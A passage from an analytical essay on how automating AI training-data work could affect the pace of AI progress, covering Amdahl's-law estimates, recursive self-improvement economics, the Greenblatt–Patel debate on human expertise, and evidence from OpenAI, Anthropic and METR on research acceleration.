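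But it is usually clear when an attack on a safeguard has succeeded, whereas a shared mistake in a legal rubric may go unnoticed. Anthropic's data review doesn't settle this either, because its stated aim was to find serious conflicts "in ways that Claude itself can detect". A mistake that Claude doesn't recognise could pass both the original checks and the review. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the sample, so outsiders can't work out how rare a problem would have to be for the review to miss it.

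Reviewing a sample is probably enough for common errors that a competent person would recognise, particularly where a program also checks the work. It protects much less against rare errors and errors that sound right to both models and reviewers. Laboratories could measure the difference by planting known errors in a batch of training data, including some their own models tend to make, and counting how many of each kind the reviewers find.

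## What faster data work would do to the pace of AI progress

Every human check adds time to the data cycle, and laboratories that hand checks to models hope to save that time. How much this would speed up AI progress depends on how much of a development round is data work, and on whether the better model from one round speeds up the next.

### One round of development

Suppose a laboratory needs ten weeks to produce an improved model: four for data work, three for training, two for evaluation and one for planning. If agents did the data work ten times as fast, it would take two working days. The round would shrink to 6.4 weeks, which makes it 1.56 times as fast. The general formula is

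speed-up of the round = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

where f is the share of the round that data work takes up and s is how many times faster that work becomes. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to weeks instead of an engineer's hours. In this example, a hundredfold speed-up gives 1.66, and even instantaneous data work gives only 1.67, because the other six weeks remain.

| Share of the round that is data work | Data work 2× faster | 10× faster | Instantaneous |
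|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

The 40% figure is invented, and there is little public information to replace it with. Epoch AI divides a frontier company's research work into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one, but it doesn't rate how long each one takes.

Faster data work also shortens a round only to the extent that other work has to wait for the data. If the team can prepare data for two of the four weeks while colleagues evaluate the previous model, the round already takes only eight weeks. Removing the remaining two weeks of data work would make the round at most 1.33 times as fast.

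A tenfold speed-up of all four weeks is optimistic too. In AutoDataBench, the best agents produced a usable task only about one time in five. If experts still needed one of the four weeks to decide what counts as good work, and agents did the other three weeks' work ten times as fast, the round would take 7.3 weeks, a speed-up of 1.37 times.

After a tenfold speed-up, data work would make up only 6% of the round, so speeding it up further would barely shorten the round. According to Help Net Security's account of OpenAI's September report, the company expects something similar across its research, where tasks that are hard to automate could hold progress back as they take up more of researchers' time.

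### More data instead of shorter rounds

The formula assumes that every round uses the same amount and quality of data, but a team might prefer to make more data. If agents in the ten-week example produced twice as many tasks, data work would take 0.8 weeks, and training would take six weeks instead of three on the same hardware. The round would last 9.8 weeks, almost as long as before, but the model would have learned from twice as much material.

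Testing the tasks also uses computing. At Greenblatt's estimate of $0.10 to $1 for a long rollout, 64 attempts at each of 100,000 candidate tasks cost between $640,000 and $6.4 million. If a generator writes ten times as many candidates, testing them costs ten times as much. Unless the laboratory buys more processors, it has to take some of this computing from training.

Better data can matter more than extra tasks or a shorter schedule. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, gave an agent 11,000 hours on H100 processors to find the best mixture of training data for a small model that handles images and text. The training code and evaluation were fixed. The company's researchers had already used more than 200,000 hours of computing, and their best mixture gave an average score of 58.8%. The agent's mixture raised it to 62.8%.

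At $3 an hour, the price that Rank and colleagues gave for an H100, the agent's experiments would cost about $33,000 and the researchers' more than $600,000. The agent could build on what the earlier experiments had taught the team, so the gap doesn't show that it was 18 times as efficient. Still, it improved a strong human-made dataset at a price most laboratories would readily pay. An improvement like this doesn't change the length of the round, so the formula would not capture it.

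### When better models make better data

A model that can reliably repair the date parser is also better able to write a harder parsing task, with tests that catch the usual shortcuts. Training on such tasks produces a stronger model, which can write even harder tasks. This feedback is the argument for expecting automated data work to do more than save a few weeks. Progress will accelerate without other help only if each round produces larger gains than the last.

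Economists express this through software efficiency, which doubles when training a model to a given level of ability takes half as much computing. If AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency lets the same hardware do twice as much of it, progress accelerates when each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of efficiency. If it yields 1.2, successive gains are 1, 1.2, 1.44 doublings and so on. If it yields 0.8, the gains shrink, and the total never exceeds 1 / (1 − 0.8), or five doublings.

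AI doesn't do all the research yet, so Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, split the condition into three factors:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This places the fully automated case almost exactly on the dividing line. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A doubling of efficiency corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points.

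They know least about the middle factor, so they calculate how large it must be for the loop to sustain its own acceleration. Each additional ECI point must make research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% per ECI point. Claude gained 16 ECI points between the 3.7 Sonnet model of February 2025 and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point.

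A feedback loop of this strength would still more than double the value of an improvement before dying out. At 9%, an initial doubling of efficiency leads to a further 0.56 of a doubling, then 0.32 and so on, approaching a total of about 2.3 doublings.

The result is also sensitive to the estimates used. The threefold annual growth in efficiency is an estimate for pretraining, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold growth for the whole of training. Using the tenfold figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds.

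The recent rate also depends on when the gain came. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight of the 16 points, the rate over those points would be about 19% per point, above the original threshold. The calculation is therefore not good evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but it can't rule one out for the near future. Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and think the effect of capability on research has been growing.

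### What could stall the loop

Limited computing power is the most familiar obstacle. Some improvements to algorithms help only in larger training runs, so a laboratory with fixed hardware might gain little from discovering them. Similarly, a company's hardest new tasks may be useless for training until it has a larger base model that can sometimes solve them. Adding researchers, human or AI, also increases demand for experiments, which compete for the same processors.

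Progress can be uneven inside the training process too. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of building a model, and agents make one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls to 55% of its original level, a 1.8-fold improvement, and the other step now accounts for most of it. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", which ends unless agents also start to improve the other step. Some steps also have little room to improve. Code that already uses half of a processor's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

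Their model treats data as a separate input to capability. If models can't produce some kind of data, such as an experienced surgeon's judgement, a shortage of it could slow the feedback loop. A laboratory can get round this by spending the extra revenue from better models on experts, but only as fast as companies can sell products and recruit people. The calculation behind the 15% leaves data out, and there are almost no estimates of what laboratories spend on it. So the best available model of the feedback loop doesn't yet give a figure for how much automated data work would add to the pace of progress.

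### The case that better environments are already in the trend

In a September 2025 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt argued that better training environments had probably driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. The post answered people who thought laboratories had so far trained on poor environments and expected performance to leap once good ones arrived. Greenblatt replied that a steady trend consists of many such advances, each of which feels like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and that progress would have slowed without them.

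He made the same point about effort. A company that moves engineers to building environments takes them off other work that was probably almost as useful. It gains only the difference in value between the new environments and that other work, which is much smaller than the full value of the environments.

He also doubted that models would suddenly become able to build their own environments. Before a model can build a good environment alone, it can help people build mediocre ones, so the benefit arrives in small steps. He accepted that the loop could in principle make progress faster than exponential, but expected it to build up gradually and have little visible effect on overall progress. He added that lessons about making data may become outdated quickly. A technique for writing tasks that challenge this year's model might be useless in a few years, whereas a better training algorithm may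 stay useful for longer.

In a footnote, he guessed that models would need a time horizon of at least 24 hours at 80% reliability to do most of this work, with people only making suggestions. That means completing four out of five tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. He expected this in "maybe like 3 years", around September 2028.

Measurements from 2026 are well short of that level. METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more at 50% reliability, and considers longer readings unreliable with its current tasks. The model's horizon at 80% reliability is necessarily shorter. OpenAI estimates that in October, agents succeeded on their own at 35% of real assignments inside the company that would take a person four to eight hours. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language account of the company's November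 report, adds that the success rate was 29% for building training and evaluation environments.

These numbers don't refute the guess, whose deadline is still almost two years away. METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to grade, while OpenAI's assignments can depend on a large and changing code base. The 29% is probably the more relevant figure for environment building. It also fits Greenblatt's picture of gradual change, since an agent that succeeds three times in ten is already useful to an engineer who checks its work.

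### Greenblatt and Patel on human expertise

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel has long been sceptical of runaway AI progress because he thinks most progress depends on data from human experts. He and Greenblatt argued about this in *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast.

Greenblatt's median expectation is that full automation of AI research, perhaps around 2030 or 2031, would bring four or five years of progress in a single year. He believes Anthropic's Mythos used a little over 1,000 times as much computing as GPT-3, from 2020. He thinks a model trained today with GPT-3's computing would be moderately better than GPT-4. If he is right, better methods and data have made up for part of the gap in computing, but far from all of it. He estimates that five years of overall progress with little extra computing would take about eight years' worth of improvement in methods and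 data.

Patel objected that a large part of the improvement since GPT-3 came from an industry worth tens of billions of dollars that turns experts' judgement into training examples and environments. He said a laboratory in 2022 would have found it very difficult to make GPT-3.5 good at coding without human experts. An AI meant to run a chip factory or get a bill through Congress would need similar examples and environments for those jobs.

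Greenblatt answered that the amount of expert work had not held environments back. Developers now know much better which environments they want and how to structure them, and they use a great deal of AI labour to build them. In his view, removing the last two doublings of expert data, leaving a quarter of today's volume, "would not make a huge difference".

Patel noted that Google was reportedly paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, which makes such environments. Greenblatt guessed that laboratories spend between a tenth and a twentieth as much on data as on computing. Patel replied that oil accounts for about 1.5% of economic output, but that the economy would stop without it.

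Both can be right, because they were talking about different changes. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard result from economics. If a company divides its budget well, an input's share of the budget approximates the percentage gain in output from 1% more of that input. At Greenblatt's ratios, data makes up 5 to 9% of combined spending on data and computing. Cutting expert data to a quarter of its current amount would reduce output by about 6 to 12%, which supports Greenblatt. But the rule holds only near current levels of spending. It doesn't cover removing experts altogether, and the oil comparison is a good argument against doing that.

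Greenblatt expects that training environments already look quite different from real use, and that the gap is closed by a small amount of realistic data and by transfer, where training on one kind of work improves performance on another. A future model could practise learning quickly in thousands of varied environments, then learn a chip engineer's job on site. Patel objected that a brilliant new graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt replied that a fast learner with time to practise and talk to people would do a pretty good job, because most fields are fairly shallow.

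His best example also shows the limits of this. He said that an AI can learn as much about a large code base in an hour as a person does in a few weeks, but doesn't match someone who has worked on it for two years. Patel's experts are valuable for that kind of long experience. Greenblatt expects the gap to keep closing, and notes that it is hard to name an intellectual task on which models haven't improved since GPT-4. Such broad improvement is good evidence for some transfer, but we can't tell how much of it came from transfer and how much from data that companies bought for those tasks in the meantime.

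Patel later wrote that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that such a speed-up is plausible. The two agreed that the strength of transfer is an empirical question. Results from automated data work so far give some support to both views. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, models wrote rubrics about as well as people did, but only when the models had a good reference answer to work from.

### When data progress is algorithmic progress

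Beren Millidge, whose essay Cunningham and colleagues cite, goes further than Patel and claims that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as whatever improvement the growth in computing can't explain. Gains from a better-filtered web dataset therefore count as algorithmic progress, even if the training code hasn't changed.

Whether this supports Patel depends on where the better data came from. Greenblatt attributes most of the improvement in pretraining data to research on which texts help and to tedious work on filtering. An agent with some processors can run such experiments without hiring experts, as Hugging Face's agent did with its mixtures. If most data progress came from this kind of work, automation could speed up a large part of what economists call algorithmic progress. But if most of it came from experts who wrote down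 what they knew, the same claim would be a reason to expect a bottleneck.

Cunningham and colleagues suspect that better filtering of pretraining data is a one-time gain, since a laboratory can throw out the bad pages only once. They think the supply of post-training data can grow more easily and that AI could help design training environments. They also cite a more optimistic finding that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same amount of data.

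Patel is running an experiment on part of this with Jerry Han, a college student. They are training models with today's best methods on datasets from each year between 2019 and 2026, and with each year's methods on today's best data. The results should show how much of the improvement came from data, but they won't show how much of the better data needed experts. To test that, Greenblatt proposed having Mythos build one post-training process with current methods and very few experts, and another with 2024 methods and a great many experts. He expects the first to do quite well, but neither he nor Patel reported having run the test.

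### Whether progress has sped up

By late 2026, AI was clearly changing how researchers work, but the evidence that it had changed the pace of progress was weaker. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae notes that some of this increase may have occurred because researchers changed which tasks they delegate. In October, agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May.

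Researchers can now test some experimental tools in one day instead of several, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). But more activity doesn't prove that science is moving faster, because some of it may be work that nobody would have bothered to do before, as with Anthropic's extra code.

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. In the formula that Tadepalli took from Greenblatt, losing 30% of computing cuts progress by 15%, and losing 40% of labour cuts it by about 24%. If losing the agents would slow progress by the same amounts, having them raises it by about 17% on the first answer and 32% on the second. These estimates are rough, because the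 questions were hypothetical and the formula is crude, but both are far below the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported.

Scores on the capabilities index suggest a change of similar size. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that, on OpenAI's own version of the index, the company's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. The difference can't safely be credited to AI, because the two figures cover different periods and sets of models, and computing power also grew. METR (2026) adds that capability trends lag, since a better research process affects them only after it has produced a new model.

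Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. That finding is compatible with a good deal of automation, because in the ten-week example even instantaneous data work wouldn't double the pace of progress. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, from the same month, the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's November figures look less flat, but they come from its own classifier and from whatever work its staff happened to delegate.

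METR later found an acceleration at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI. Tadepalli's objection about growing computing power applies to data work too, because an automated generator and more processors for rollouts would probably arrive together, and each would make the other look more effective.

Tests of complete research projects give more direct evidence about what is missing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Two papers are a very small sample, but the grading is unusually good because the graders had spent months on the same questions and could tell a real answer from one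 that only looked right.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the AI as Normal Technology article that accompanies the paper, connects this to Amdahl's law. If the remaining obstacles are hard to remove, even a hundredfold speed-up of the engineering would change the overall pace only a little. David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI took up the same question in October 2026 in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* and gave their answer in the subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

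Based on these sources, AI seems to have sped up progress somewhat by late 2026, probably by less than a factor of two. None of them isolates the part that came from data work.

### What would change first

Fields where a program can check the answer would probably advance faster than others, because a generator can discard its bad tasks without expert review and a lab can run the loop many times a day. Cunningham and colleagues expect an acceleration to appear first in areas such as software, games and mathematics, with messier fields lagging. An index built from benchmarks could exaggerate overall progress, because benchmarks only cover tasks whose answers can be graded.

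Agents can still fail at work that is easy to check. OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 25% of assignments to write code for running its models, even though a computer can test whether such code works and how fast it is. They succeeded at 69% of communication assignments and 58% of analysis assignments. Large, intertwined systems seem to be harder for agents than self-contained tasks, and some training environments are such systems. Greenblatt expects agents to have the most difficulty with decisions about very large experiments, because a laboratory gets few attempts at them and can't easily turn them into practice tasks.

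Spending would move from wages to computing, and at OpenAI this has started. The median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day in October at list prices, up 62% in one month. That would pay three engineers $100 an hour for an eight-hour day. OpenAI's real cost is presumably lower, because it doesn't pay list prices. According to Infobae, the company asked 28 researchers to choose between its newest internal model and a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model, and 27 preferred the newest model.

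Automating data work would remove some of the delay caused by hiring. A laboratory can reassign processors to task generation within hours, but it may need months to find and train a hundred accountants. Automation would also make data work more vulnerable to shortages of computing power, and favour companies that own a lot of it. Those companies would still need some accountants, because if all the models get a tax rule wrong in the same way, running more rollouts won't reveal the error.

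Faster data work would leave less time for review between one model and the next. In the ten-week example, making data work ten times faster raises the number of rounds from about five a year to eight. If each model still got two weeks of evaluation, the evaluators would need about 16 weeks a year instead of 10. Evaluation would grow from 20% to 31% of each round, and managers looking for further time savings would notice the larger share. If the evaluators had to test eight models in the time they used to spend on five, each model would get about nine days.

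A laboratory can hire more reviewers to make up for this. OpenAI reports that documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and transfers, with the fastest growth after the Hugging Face incident in July. But some faults take time to appear, however many people are reviewing. If users needed six months to notice that a model misreads Canadian dates, the mistake would pass through four rounds of training data in that time, instead of two or three.
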